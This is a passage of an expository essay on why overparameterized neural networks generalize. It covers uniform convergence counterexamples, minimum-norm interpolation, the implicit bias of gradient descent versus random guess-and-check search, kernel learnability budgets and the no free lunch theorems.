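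Nagarajan and Kolter also trained a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units. Its inputs were points in 1,000 dimensions, with one class on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a sphere of radius 1.1. As the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 points, the test error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√m.

Moving each training point to the nearest point on the other sphere and switching its label produced a bad sample. It has the same distribution as the original, but the network misclassified every point in it. The network's decision boundary bends around individual training points. These bends rarely affect new points, because in 1,000 dimensions a new point is almost never close to a training point.

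The researchers conjecture that ordinary deep networks behave similarly, with a decision boundary that is simple at a large scale but has many small fluctuations. However, the spheres are an artificial problem, and the result for them rests on experiments rather than a complete proof. The work also leaves open whether uniform convergence could explain networks trained with weight decay or another explicit regularizer. Ebtekar and colleagues consider it unclear whether uniform convergence explains why practical networks avoid overfitting, and cite evidence on both sides.

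### Errors in the harmless direction

In Nagarajan and Kolter's construction, the classifier's error on the reversed sample is much higher than its test error. This does no harm to a learner who wants to avoid overfitting, because that learner only needs to limit how far the test error can exceed the training error. For the functions in their smallest class, this excess is at most ε because their test error is at most ε. As Ebtekar and colleagues note, the impossibility result therefore cannot carry over to one-sided uniform convergence.

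But this one-sided guarantee is circular. It holds because we have already restricted the class to functions with low test error, so it cannot explain why their test error is low. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their theorem covers only two-sided bounds, but reply that existing techniques control both directions. Rademacher complexity, for example, does so because reversing all the coin tosses swaps functions that look too good on a sample with functions that look too bad, and leaves the complexity unchanged. Nagarajan and Kolter also prove that PAC-Bayes bounds, which usually have a one-sided form, are nearly vacuous in their construction.

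Another reply applies uniform convergence to a surrogate for the learned function. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (*In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, 2020) bound the learned function's error through its disagreement with a nearby surrogate, much as Bazinet and colleagues did later. The surrogate may fit the training data less well, but it belongs to a class for which uniform convergence holds.

The simplest surrogate in the linear construction is the learned classifier with its noise weights set to zero. It has only a few weights left, so an ordinary uniform convergence bound works well. The two classifiers disagree on about one in 25,000 new examples when D = 1,000m. Nagarajan and Kolter had considered this smaller classifier, but objected that a bound for it would not fully explain why the original generalizes. The surrogate argument fills this gap by combining the bound with a fact about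 the source of the data, that new noise is almost perpendicular to old noise.

### Low norms among functions that fit perfectly

Noisy labels create a further difficulty for interpolators, which are functions that fit the training data perfectly. Suppose even the best possible function has a test error of q. An interpolator has a training error of 0 and a test error of at least q, so the gap between the two is at least q however much data it has. Sterkenburg and colleagues infer that bounds on this gap must be vacuous. That inference is too strong, because a bound of exactly q would show that the interpolator is as good as possible. But there is no room for the loose constants that most bounds contain. If q is 0.3 in a problem with two labels, a bound twice as large as necessary is 0.6, which is worse than the 0.5 error expected from guessing.

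Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, study this difficulty in linear regression. A few signal features determine the label, apart from random noise of variance σ², and a huge number of tiny junk features are irrelevant to it. The squares of an input's junk features add up to about λ, which grows more slowly than m. The learner picks the interpolator with the smallest norm.

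The junk features let the learner fit the label noise. Each example has its own direction in the junk features, almost perpendicular to all the others, so the learner can correct its prediction on each example separately. A correction of size e adds about e²/λ to the squared norm, and all m corrections add about mσ²/λ. A new input has a new junk direction, so the corrections hardly affect its prediction. The test error therefore approaches σ², the lowest possible value.

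An ordinary norm-based bound cannot show this. For m = 10,000, λ = 100 and σ² = 1, the learned function has a norm of about 10 if the true weights are close to zero. A bound based on this norm must cover every function with a norm up to 10. One such function has a signal weight that is off by about 7, and junk weights with a total norm of about 7. The junk weights cancel part of the signal weight's error on the training inputs, but not on new inputs. This function has a training error of about 41.5 and a test error of about 51, so its gap is about 9.5, while the learned function's gap is about 1.

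As m/λ grows, the worst gap in the ball tends to infinity. Zhou and colleagues proved this for the two-sided gap and conjectured it for the one-sided gap. Ebtekar and colleagues proved the conjecture for problems with at least one signal feature, using functions in which junk weights hide part of a wrong signal. These functions have lower training error than true error, so the failure is more serious than the one in Nagarajan and Kolter's construction. But it concerns the whole norm ball, which includes functions the learner would never return, such as one with a training error of 41.5.

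Zhou and colleagues therefore restrict the ball to interpolators. Suppose an interpolator has an error of a in a signal weight. Its junk weights must correct for this error as well as for the noise, so their squared norm is at least about m(σ² + a²)/λ. The interpolator's test error is σ² + a², so if its norm is at most α times the minimum, its test error is at most about α²σ². For a norm 10% above the minimum, this bound is about 1.21σ², and for the minimum-norm interpolator it approaches σ².

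This is the best result for norms in this literature, because it explains a success that the usual norm-based bound misses. But the argument doesn't require measuring distance from zero. If we take any fixed weight vector w₀ and subtract its predictions on the signal features from the labels, we get the same kind of problem with different true weights, so the same argument limits the test error of interpolators close to w₀. A small norm helps here because distance from the centre indicates how much an interpolator uses junk features to correct its predictions.

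In 2021, Koehler, Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro extended the approach to interpolators in any class of linear functions, for normally distributed inputs. Their bound uses the Gaussian width of the class, which is like Rademacher complexity but with normally distributed noise instead of coin tosses. The bound covers other norms, such as the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

Bartlett and Long found a limit to such explanations by studying bounds for the minimum-norm interpolator that depend only on the learned function, the number of examples and the confidence level. Under a mild condition on how the bound changes with the sample size, any valid bound of this kind must sometimes stay above a fixed constant while the true excess error goes to zero. This result doesn't apply to the bounds of Zhou, Koehler and their co-authors, which also use information about the distribution of the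 inputs. In the example with junk features, we can infer that an interpolator with a norm of 10 is good only if we know the size of the junk features and the amount of label noise.

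## What makes an algorithm pick one function that fits

The minimum-norm interpolator predicts well in the regression problem with junk features, but infinitely many other functions fit the same data, and many of them predict badly. All of these functions have zero training error, so minimizing it can't single out one that predicts well. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that the classical theory leaves the choice among them to the optimization procedure, which it does not analyze.

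A learner that chose at random among the functions that fit would generalize badly. In the toy problem, choosing uniformly gives the right answer only one time in nineteen at each unseen input. Ebtekar and colleagues add that it doesn't help to test each pick on a few held-out inputs and redraw until one passes, because the answers at all the remaining inputs are still uniformly random.

Neural networks do far better than this even without a penalty in the training loss. *Implicit bias* is the usual name for a preference among functions that comes from the training procedure. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), a short survey, describes a widespread belief that this bias is a key factor in how networks generalize. It depends on the algorithm, the initial weights, and the parametrization, which is the rule that turns weights into a function, and a Rademacher bound includes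 none of these.

### Gradient descent stays close to its starting point

Linear regression with more weights than examples is the clearest case. Gradient descent starts from some weight vector w₀ and repeatedly subtracts a small multiple of the gradient of the training loss. For the squared loss, the gradient is

(2/m) Σ (⟨w, xᵢ⟩ − yᵢ) xᵢ,

which is a weighted sum of the training inputs. So after any number of steps, the total change w − w₀ is also a weighted sum of the training inputs.

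Suppose that the data can be fitted exactly and the steps are small enough for the training loss to converge to zero. The weights then converge to some interpolator ŵ. Let v be any other interpolator. Because v and ŵ make the same prediction on every training input, their difference v − ŵ is perpendicular to every xᵢ. It is therefore also perpendicular to ŵ − w₀, which is a weighted sum of the xᵢ. Pythagoras's theorem gives

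‖v − w₀‖² = ‖v − ŵ‖² + ‖ŵ − w₀‖².

Gradient descent therefore returns ŵ, the interpolator closest to its starting point w₀. If w₀ is zero, ŵ is the interpolator with the smallest norm. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses only a few examples at each step, has the same property whenever it converges to an interpolator, because its steps are also weighted sums of training inputs.

A linear model with weights (w₁, w₂) fits the single training example x = (1, 1), y = 2 if w₁ + w₂ = 2. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at every step, so the difference w₁ − w₂ keeps its starting value. From (0, 0), gradient descent reaches (1, 1). From (3, 0), it reaches (2.5, −0.5). At the new input (1, 0), the first solution predicts 1 and the second predicts 2.5.

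Changing the parametrization has a similar effect. Suppose the learner stores u = w₂/3 instead of w₂, so that the model's output is w₁x₁ + 3ux₂. The model can still represent the same functions, and starting at zero still means starting from the zero function. But the gradient for u is three times the gradient for w₂, and each change in u changes w₂ by three times as much, so each step moves w₂ nine times as far as before. Gradient descent therefore puts most of the weight on the second input.

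| Numbers the learner adjusts | Starting w₁ and w₂ | Final w₁ and w₂ | Norm of the final weights | Prediction at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ and w₂ | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 1.41 | 1 |
| w₁ and w₂ | (3, 0) | (2.5, −0.5) | 2.55 | 2.5 |
| w₁ and w₂/3 | (0, 0) | (0.2, 1.8) | 1.81 | 0.2 |

All three learners search the class of linear functions of two inputs and reach zero training error, so any bound on the class is the same for each of them.

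Low norm thus comes from starting at zero. Suppose we fit a real cubic to the toy problem's three points by running gradient descent on its coefficients. Starting from zero, gradient descent converges to a cubic of norm 0.91 that lies close to f₁ and predicts about 0.38 at input 0. Starting from the cubic of norm 389, it does not move, because that cubic already fits the points. An explicit penalty λ‖w‖² would remove the dependence on the starting point, because the penalized loss has only one minimum, but we would still be choosing zero, now as the centre of the penalty.

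### Classification and the largest margin

The starting point matters less for linear classifiers with the logistic loss. This loss is never exactly zero, so once a classifier gets every training example right, making all its weights larger reduces the loss further. The weights therefore grow without limit, and the starting point becomes negligible in comparison. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) recounts a 2018 proof by Soudry and co-authors that the direction of the weights converges to that of the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training example. The loss function thus also affects which function training finds. *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse* (2021) lists this result beside the tendency towards small weights under the squared loss.

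The maximum-margin classifier has the same direction as the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. So a norm measured from zero matters here even if training starts somewhere else. The result depends on the parametrization, since tripling one feature can change which classifier has the largest margin. It also describes the limit of infinite training, and real training may stop long before the starting point becomes irrelevant.

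### Some functions take up more of parameter space

An algorithm can also favour some functions without using gradients. *Guess and check* draws all the weights at random, checks whether the resulting function fits the training data, and starts again if it doesn't. It doesn't try to find good weights among those that fit, but if many more settings of the weights compute one fitting function than another, it will return that function more often.

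*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) gives a minimal example. A function's description is a string of 0s and 1s that ends with a special marker, and the computer ignores anything after the marker. If 100 bits are drawn at random, a function whose description takes 10 bits, marker included, appears whenever the first 10 bits match that description, because the other 90 can be anything. Its probability is at least 2⁻¹⁰. A function that needs all 100 bits may have a probability of only 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

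These probabilities resemble the shares in the Occam bound, but they come from the redundancy of the strings, not from a decision to favour short descriptions. If we instead draw uniformly from the list of valid descriptions, each without the ignored bits, the preference disappears unless several descriptions give the same function.

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) looked for this effect in a small neural network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units, and one output. There are 128 possible combinations of input values, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possible functions. The network was flexible enough to fit all 1,000 randomly chosen functions that the researchers trained it on.

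The researchers then drew 100 million random settings of the weights and recorded which function each one computed. Some functions turned up repeatedly, although even one repetition would be extraordinarily improbable if all functions were equally likely. The researchers measured a function's complexity by writing its 128 outputs as a string and estimating how far a Lempel–Ziv method, which looks for repeated pieces, could compress it. A function with complexity K had a probability of at most about 2^(−0.38K).

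They also trained the network on half of the 128 inputs and compared it with a learner that picks uniformly at random from all functions that fit the training data. Both fitted that data perfectly and could produce practically the same functions. For simple target functions, the network found much simpler functions than the uniform learner and made fewer errors on the other half of the inputs.

A trained network differs from a uniform learner in other ways too, so this comparison doesn't establish that the uneven probabilities cause the good predictions. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) therefore varied the strength of the preference for simple functions. They used tanh networks with ten layers of 40 units, in which larger random weights weaken this preference. It was strong when the weights had a standard deviation of 1 and weaker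 when the standard deviation was 8. Networks trained from the larger weights did significantly worse on simple targets, and both kinds did poorly on very complex ones.

Even with the weaker preference, the researchers estimate that the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. But the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ, so complex functions can be more likely in total even though each one is less likely. With a standard deviation of 1, the probability of each function fell with complexity about as fast as the number of functions rose, so a random network was almost equally likely to have any level of complexity. With a standard deviation of 8, the probability fell more slowly than the number rose, and most random networks were complex.

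In another experiment, with 100 training inputs, Mingard and colleagues discarded every function above a certain complexity. As they raised this limit beyond the target's complexity, the uniform learner's error grew steadily. The error of the network with the strong preference for simple functions barely changed, because it seldom picked the more complex functions that the higher limit allowed.

The standard deviation also sets the starting point for training, so larger starting weights may have made gradient descent itself work less well. But the researchers could predict the main trends without running gradient descent, by combining the probabilities from random weights with an estimate of how likely functions of each complexity were to fit the training data. The preprint of this work, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), also cites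 earlier evidence that SGD finds functions with roughly the same probabilities as random sampling does.

### Random search against gradient descent

If random sampling and SGD find much the same functions, then guess and check should predict about as well as SGD. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* by training networks with several methods that use no gradients, including guess and check. They found that, with very small training sets, these methods reached a test accuracy comparable to that of SGD. They concluded that the implicit bias of neural networks is generic and doesn't depend strongly on the optimizer.

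Training sets had to be small because random search takes so many attempts. A learner that guesses binary labels at random fits 16 examples once in 65,536 attempts and 32 examples once in about 4.3 billion.

Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison and found a problem with the starting weights, which Chiang and colleagues had drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, a much wider range than usual. A network with such large weights produces large outputs, so its loss is already tiny when it first gets every training example right. The gradients are then tiny as well, and SGD practically stops while the margin is still small. The maximum-margin theorem describes where a linear classifier ends up after very long training, but these networks made little progress after fitting the training data.

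In the main test, Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 small convolutional networks on 16 images of handwritten 0s and 7s. With the large starting weights, SGD averaged 83.6% test accuracy and guess and check averaged 82.8%. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%, while guess and check stayed about the same. Running SGD on networks that guess and check had found also improved almost all of them, although they already fitted the training data perfectly.

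The scale of the weights doesn't affect guess and check, because rescaling a layer of these ReLU networks leaves their classifications unchanged. A preference for small weights therefore can't explain why guess and check reaches 82.8% accuracy rather than the 50% expected by chance.

These numbers support both sides to some extent. Mingard and colleagues distinguish why overparameterized networks generalize at all from how a network that already generalizes reasonably well can do better. In this experiment, the architecture alone accounts for most of the improvement over guessing. But SGD also matters, cutting the remaining error from about 17% to under 4%.

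Peleg and Hein also varied the width and depth of the networks. SGD did better in wider networks on both handwritten digits and CIFAR10 photographs, while the results of guess and check mostly stayed the same. They attribute this improvement to SGD, which found larger margins in wider networks. Depth affected the two methods more similarly. Guess and check did worse in deeper networks, and SGD did worse or stayed level. They attribute this effect to the architecture, but don't claim that depth is harmful with larger training sets.

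Chiang and colleagues had found instead that guess and check improved with width. They compared networks that had a similar loss after dividing each network's output by the product of its layers' norms. Peleg and Hein object that this product is too crude for comparing networks of different widths. When they divided by an estimate of how fast the output can change with the input, the trend reversed. They therefore base their main conclusions on test accuracy, which does not require choosing a norm.

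### Why narrow networks take up so much room

Buzaglo and colleagues proved that guess and check generalizes if a sufficiently narrow network could have produced the labels. They call this narrow network the teacher and the wide network that the learner samples the student. Let p be the probability that a student with random weights computes the same function as the teacher. For two-way classification, guess and check then has a test error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of training examples is at least

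(ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε.

The proof is a counting argument. On average, the learner needs about 1/p draws to find a function equivalent to the teacher, and such a function always fits. The search therefore usually ends within a modest multiple of 1/p draws. Since the draws don't depend on the data, we can imagine making them all beforehand. The learner then chooses from a finite class of roughly 1/p functions, and the logarithm of that number is ln(1/p).

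It remains to show that p is not too small. Suppose the student has 100 inputs, one hidden layer of 1,000 units and a single output, each weight takes one of 16 values, including zero, and the teacher has only 10 hidden units. The student computes the teacher's function if 10 of its units copy the teacher's and the other 990 have outgoing weights of zero. This fixes the 1,000 weights into the copied units and all 1,000 outgoing weights. The other 99,000 weights have no effect, so they can take any value. So p is at least 16⁻²⁰⁰⁰, and about 56,000 examples are enough for a test error below 10% with 95% confidence. A bound based on the number of functions the student can represent would require about 2.8 million examples.

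In deeper networks, the required number of examples grows roughly with the product of the teacher's and student's widths. If each unit has a scaling factor that can switch it off, as in some common architectures, the number grows only linearly with the student's width. The bound contains no norm. Buzaglo and colleagues point out that a norm-based bound could avoid depending on the student's width, but would grow exponentially with depth in a comparable setting.

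The researchers calculate that ResNet18, a standard image classifier, would have a guaranteed error of 30% on ImageNet if a teacher network with about one eighth as many channels in each layer, and some 241,000 weights in total, could produce the correct labels. Nobody knows whether such a network exists. If it doesn't, the theorem gives no guarantee, so the preference for narrow networks is useful only when it suits the data.

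The main theorem also requires weights with a limited number of values, because an exact copy of the teacher has probability zero when the weights are continuous. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, October 2026) solves this problem for ReLU networks of any depth. Its construction lets the copied weights differ slightly from the teacher's, provided that small changes don't alter the teacher's output much. Strongly negative biases keep the unneeded units off, so the weights on their outgoing connections can take any value. For a teacher of width w and depth d and a student of width W and depth D, the probability of a wrong prediction after n examples is at most of order wdWD/n, ignoring logarithmic factors.

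Madhow and Wang also allow some of the training labels to be wrong. The sampled network must fit the wrong labels too, but the proof shows that a fairly small network can do so by adding narrow spikes to the true function at the affected inputs. If a fraction ε of the labels is wrong, the bound on the error is roughly Wε over a range of sample sizes, where W is the network's width. This guarantee is weak for wide networks, since Wε reaches 1 with a width of 100 and 1% of the labels wrong. They acknowledge that nobody could use their learning rule in practice, and defend it as a way to isolate what the architecture contributes.

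### Width, depth and the remaining dispute

In some cases, random search also provably fails where gradient descent succeeds. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studied matrix factorization, in which a learner tries to recover a matrix from a few measurements by writing it as a product of several weight matrices. The true matrix has low rank, so its rows are all combinations of a few patterns.

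One theorem shows that as the weight matrices get wider while the measurements stay the same, guess and check eventually does no better than drawing weights once and ignoring the data. The theorem covers linear networks and activation functions such as tanh. When the matrices are very wide, the entries of their product behave like independent random numbers, so fitting the measured part gives no information about the rest. An earlier theorem shows that gradient descent from small starting weights recovers the matrix in the two-layer linear case, under a standard condition on the measurements.

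Depth had the opposite effect. Alexander and colleagues proved that, for linear networks and a true matrix of rank one, guess and check's probability of failure shrinks in proportion to 1/d as the depth d grows. A product of many random matrices is usually close to rank one, so most deep networks that fit the measurements also have nearly the right structure elsewhere. Experiments with 5 × 5 matrices and 15 measurements agreed with both theorems.

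The result on width is compatible with the one by Buzaglo and colleagues. The number of examples required by the narrow-teacher theorem grows with the student's width, so for a fixed training set that guarantee also becomes useless once the student is wide enough. The same is true of Madhow and Wang's bound. These theorems still show that a wide student needs far fewer examples than its number of weights would suggest.

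The evidence on depth is harder to reconcile. Depth helps random search in matrix factorization but hurt it in Peleg and Hein's image experiments, which used at most a few dozen training examples. Alexander and colleagues suspect that confounding factors affected those experiments. Their own theorem on depth covers only linear networks and one way of normalizing the weights.

Repeating the guess and check experiments on an ordinary training set would not be feasible. Even if a random network that fits all the images so far had a 99% chance of fitting the next one, fitting the 50,000 training images of CIFAR10 would take about 10²¹⁸ draws.

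## Which target functions a given learner finds easy

Minimum-norm interpolation, gradient descent and random search each predict well for some target functions and badly for others. Low-norm functions are easy for a learner that searches outwards from zero, although a Rademacher bound gives no reason to prefer them.

### Targets with a small norm

Suppose the labels are the exact values of a target function f\*(x) = ⟨w\*, φ(x)⟩. In a kernel's function space, the norm of a function is the length of the shortest weight vector that computes it. Let B be the norm of f\*. The learner is given B and picks the function with the lowest training error among those with norm at most B. The loss is the absolute difference between prediction and label.

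The ball contains the target, so the approximation error is zero and so is the lowest training error. The learned function's test error is therefore just its generalization gap, which is at most the worst gap in the ball. By symmetrization and the linear bound BC/√m, with C the typical feature norm,

average test error ≤ 2BC/√m.

If the labels are noisy, the same expression limits how far the learner's average test error can exceed the target's own test error. Doubling the target's norm doubles the bound, so the learner needs four times as many examples for the same guarantee.

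A target with a norm of 10 is harder for this learner than one with a norm of 1. A ball of radius 1 doesn't contain it, and a ball of radius 10 does but has ten times the Rademacher complexity. For a low-norm target, a small ball keeps both the approximation error and the estimation error low.

Sometimes the radius is known in advance. *Ivanov-Regularised Least-Squares Estimators over Large RKHSs and Their Interpolation Spaces* (2017) gives the example of a moving particle whose velocity or acceleration has a physical limit, which bounds the norm of its trajectory. Otherwise the learner can use nested balls. This at most doubles the main term of the bound and adds a small term.

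The kernel determines which functions have a small norm. *Learning theory from first principles* (Bach, 2020) constructs kernels for periodic functions on [0, 1] by choosing a penalty for each frequency. With one of these kernels, the wave √2·cos(2πjx), which completes j cycles on the interval, has norm j. C is about 2.07, so with 10,000 examples the bound is 0.04 for one cycle and 0.41 for ten. From 22 cycles on, the bound is no lower than 0.90, the error of always predicting zero.

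Any positive penalties define a valid kernel if their reciprocals have a finite sum, so we can swap the penalties for one cycle and ten cycles. C stays the same, but the fast wave now has norm 1 and the slow wave has norm 10, so their guarantees swap as well. If the interval covers ten days of electricity demand, the ten-cycle wave is the daily pattern, and the kernel with the swapped penalties may well be the better choice.

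### A learner with another centre

The learner can also keep the kernel and move the centre of the ball. It picks a function g before seeing the data, subtracts g(x) from every label, fits the remainder with a function from a small ball around zero, and adds g back. The same argument as before gives the bound 2C‖f\* − g‖/√m.

With the original kernel and the ten-cycle wave as g, every target within distance 1 of that wave has a bound of 0.04. The centre g need not have a finite norm. Any function that jumps, such as a square wave, has an infinite norm under this kernel, so no ball around zero contains it. A learner centred on a square wave can still learn the sum of that wave and the one-cycle wave with a bound of 0.04.

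These are upper bounds, so they do not prove that distant targets are harder. We need an estimate of the error itself to show that.

### A fixed budget of learnability

*The Eigenlearning Framework* (Simon, Dickens and colleagues, 2021) gives such an estimate for kernel regression, which returns the lowest-norm function that fits the training labels. With a ridge parameter δ > 0, kernel regression penalizes the squared norm instead of requiring an exact fit.

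A kernel k(x, x′) is the inner product of the feature vectors of x and x′. For a given distribution of inputs, it has the form

k(x, x′) = λ₁φ₁(x)φ₁(x′) + λ₂φ₂(x)φ₂(x′) + …

The functions φᵢ are the kernel's eigenfunctions. They are orthogonal, meaning that the product of any two different ones averages to zero, and each has an average square of 1. The norm of φᵢ is 1/√λᵢ, where λᵢ is its eigenvalue. In Bach's example, if the inputs are uniform, the eigenfunctions are waves, and a wave with j cycles has eigenvalue 1/j².

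Let f be a target with an average square of 1, and f̂ the function that the learner returns after training on labels from f. The learnability of f is the average of f(x)·f̂(x) over inputs and training sets. For an eigenfunction, learnability lies between 0 and 1 and never falls when the learner gets another example. A learnability far below 1 implies a large error, because the mean squared error is at least (1 − learnability)².

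Simon and colleagues prove that the learnabilities of a complete set of orthogonal functions sum to m, the number of training examples, when δ = 0, and to less than m when δ is positive. This conservation law holds for every kernel and every such set of functions, provided the kernel can fit any labels on the training inputs.

The proof is short if there are finitely many possible inputs. The learned function depends linearly on the target, so f̂ = Tf for some matrix T. The sum of the learnabilities over a complete orthogonal set is the trace of T, which is the same for every such set. Because f̂ agrees with f on the training inputs, training on labels from f̂ returns f̂ again. Applying T twice therefore gives the same result as applying it once, so T is a projection, and its trace equals the dimension of its output space. That space consists of the linear combinations of the m functions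 k(·, xᵢ), one for each training input, so the trace is m.

To see how the eigenfunctions share this total, Simon and colleagues derive the approximation

learnability of φᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ),

where κ is the number that makes the learnabilities add up to m (for δ = 0). The derivation is not rigorous, since it treats the eigenfunctions' values on the training inputs as independent normal random numbers.

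Suppose a kernel has 80 eigenfunctions with the eigenvalues in the table. With 20 examples, κ is exactly 1, and with 40 it is about 0.19. The mean squared errors come from another formula in the same paper. Always predicting zero would give an error of 1.

| Eigenfunctions | Eigenvalue | Norm | Learnability, 20 examples | Error, 20 examples | Learnability, 40 examples | Error, 40 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
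| 10 | 9 | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.07 |
| 60 | 1/9 | 3 | 0.10 | 1.84 | 0.36 | 1.05 |

On the sixty high-norm functions, the learner does worse than it would if it ignored the data. It predicts as if each one were a function that its kernel favours, and with 20 examples it makes these predictions with high confidence.

The formula depends on the functions only through their eigenvalues. If we swap the eigenvalues of the first ten functions with those of ten of the last sixty, their learnabilities and errors swap too. Raising one function's eigenvalue can never lower its learnability or raise any other function's.

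### How well the theory predicts trained networks

The theory also applies to very wide neural networks, because training a network in the limit of infinite width is equivalent to kernel regression with the neural tangent kernel. Simon and colleagues first tested the conservation law on a circle of ten points. They used each of the ten eigenfunctions in turn as the target and added up the learnabilities. The sum equaled the number of training points exactly for kernel regression and approximately for wide networks, with several activation functions and depths.

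They then trained ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 500 units on larger artificial problems and on two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR10. The predicted learnabilities and errors closely matched the measured ones. When they varied the width, the predictions remained informative down to 50 units per layer.

The networks in these experiments did not behave entirely like ordinary ones, because the researchers subtracted each network's random initial function from its output throughout. This in effect moved the learner's centre to zero. Higher learning rates tended to make the match worse. The main experiments did not include convolutional networks, but the researchers cite other work in which similar equations agreed well with kernel regression using kernels from such networks.

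### A target that is hard for one learner and easy for another

The parity function on 21 coordinates, each +1 or −1, equals +1 if an even number of them are +1, and −1 otherwise. It is easy to write down, but Simon and colleagues use the conservation law to show that it is very hard to learn with a large family of kernels.

Every subset of the coordinates has its own parity function, and these functions form a complete orthogonal set. They are the eigenfunctions of every rotation-invariant kernel, including the neural tangent kernel of a fully connected network. Of the 2²⁰ parity functions on subsets of odd size, the one on all 21 coordinates has the lowest learnability. Since these learnabilities add up to at most m, the number of examples, the lowest is at most m/2²⁰. With 100,000 examples, the mean squared error on this function is therefore at least 0.82. Reducing it to 0.25 takes at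 least 524,288 examples, a quarter of all possible inputs.

A learner that considers only the 2²¹ subset parities needs about 31 examples. Each wrong parity disagrees with the right one on exactly half of the inputs, so it fits 31 random examples with probability 2⁻³¹. The chance that any wrong parity fits them all is below 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in a thousand.

This learner can find any of the two million parity functions from 31 examples, so its learnabilities add up to about two million instead of 31. This does not violate the conservation law, which holds for kernel regression because the predictions there depend linearly on the labels. A search through a list of parity functions is not linear in the labels, so the law does not limit learning in general.

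Neural networks outside the kernel limit are also biased towards particular targets. Głuch and Urbanke (2023), in *Bayes Complexity of Learners vs Overfitting*, measure a target's complexity by how rarely random weights produce a function close to it, and show that this complexity controls a PAC-Bayes bound. For ReLU networks with one input and one hidden layer, the complexity of a piecewise linear function grows with the number of times its slope changes. But for a linear model with d basis functions, every function in the class has essentially the same complexity, d, whether it is constant or highly variable.

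That result describes the limit in which the allowed distance ε from the target shrinks to zero, so it is compatible with the advantage of low-norm targets in linear models. If the random weights are normal with variance s², the complexity is roughly d·ln(1/ε) + ‖w\*‖²/(2s²), plus a constant. As ε shrinks, the first term dominates the norm term. At a fixed distance, a low-norm target still has the lower complexity.

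Architecture can also affect which functions are easy to learn. Learning a general function in high dimensions usually takes too many examples to be practical. In *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, Favero (2025) shows that infinitely wide convolutional networks can avoid this problem if the target is local, meaning it depends on small patches of the input.

### No free lunch

The parity learner avoids the budget of kernel regression, but another limit applies to every learner. Ebtekar and colleagues state it for functions that assign one of k possible answers to each of n inputs. If the learner has seen the target's values at m inputs, k^(n−m) functions agree with the observations, and at any unseen input, each of the k answers occurs in k^(n−m−1) of them.

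The proof is by counting. The observations fix m values and leave the other n − m free, with k choices for each. Fixing the answer at one unseen input leaves n − m − 1 free values.

The k^(n−m) remaining targets all produce the same training data, so the learner makes the same predictions whichever of them is the true one. At any unseen input, its prediction is right for exactly 1/k of these targets. The same is true for every other set of training labels. Averaged over all k^n targets, every learner therefore has an error rate of 1 − 1/k on unseen inputs, the same as random guessing.

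Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, give an example in which someone predicts on each of three mornings whether breakfast will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the previous days. There are eight possible histories and 128 prediction rules. Each rule makes no errors in one history, one error in three histories, two errors in three and three errors in one. So all the rules have the same average error and the same distribution of errors across the histories.

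The theorem applies when answers are scored only as right or wrong, and it need not hold for other losses. For example, if the answers are numbers and the loss is the squared difference, always predicting the middle of the range does better on average than always predicting one end.

### What the theorem rules out

The no free lunch theorem rules out an advantage averaged over all targets with equal weight. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) explains that a learner's performance depends on an inner product of two vectors, each with one entry per target. In the simplest case, one vector lists the learner's error on each target and the other lists each target's probability. The theorem fixes the sum of the errors, but the learner can still do well if its errors are low on the targets that are likely to occur.

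Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that weighting all targets equally amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, because the label of an unseen input is then a coin toss whatever the learner has observed. Almost all of the targets in such an average also lack any pattern worth exploiting. A bound in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) implies that at most one in about 524,000 binary labellings has a description at least 20 bits shorter than the list of its labels.

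David Wolpert, who proved well-known versions of the theorem in the 1990s, anticipated this objection and never claimed that all algorithms do equally well in practice. He argued that unequal weights could favour one algorithm just as easily as another, so anyone who relies on them has to justify them. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this argument again gives equal weight to all possible weightings, which Wolpert has not justified either. The reply seems right insofar as counting targets cannot establish how likely each one is. For the same reason, counting cannot establish that the unequal weights a learner relies on are correct.

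A weaker version of the theorem needs no weights. Suppose there are two possible answers and the learner sees at most half of the inputs. Its average error over all targets is at least 1/2 on the unseen inputs, and hence at least 1/4 over all inputs. So its error is at least 1/4 on some target. A learner that ignores the data and always returns that target has an error of 0 on it. Therefore, no learner that uses only data can do well on every target that some other learner does well on.

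This is compatible with the guarantees of learning theory because those guarantees are relative to a class of functions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe many standard algorithms as taking both the data and such a class as inputs. For any small class the user supplies, uniform convergence is a good reason to minimize the training error rather than maximize it, but it does not justify the choice of class.

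### Learning from past problems

Experience may tell us which class to use. If low-norm or low-degree functions fitted most earlier problems well, they will presumably fit the next one too.

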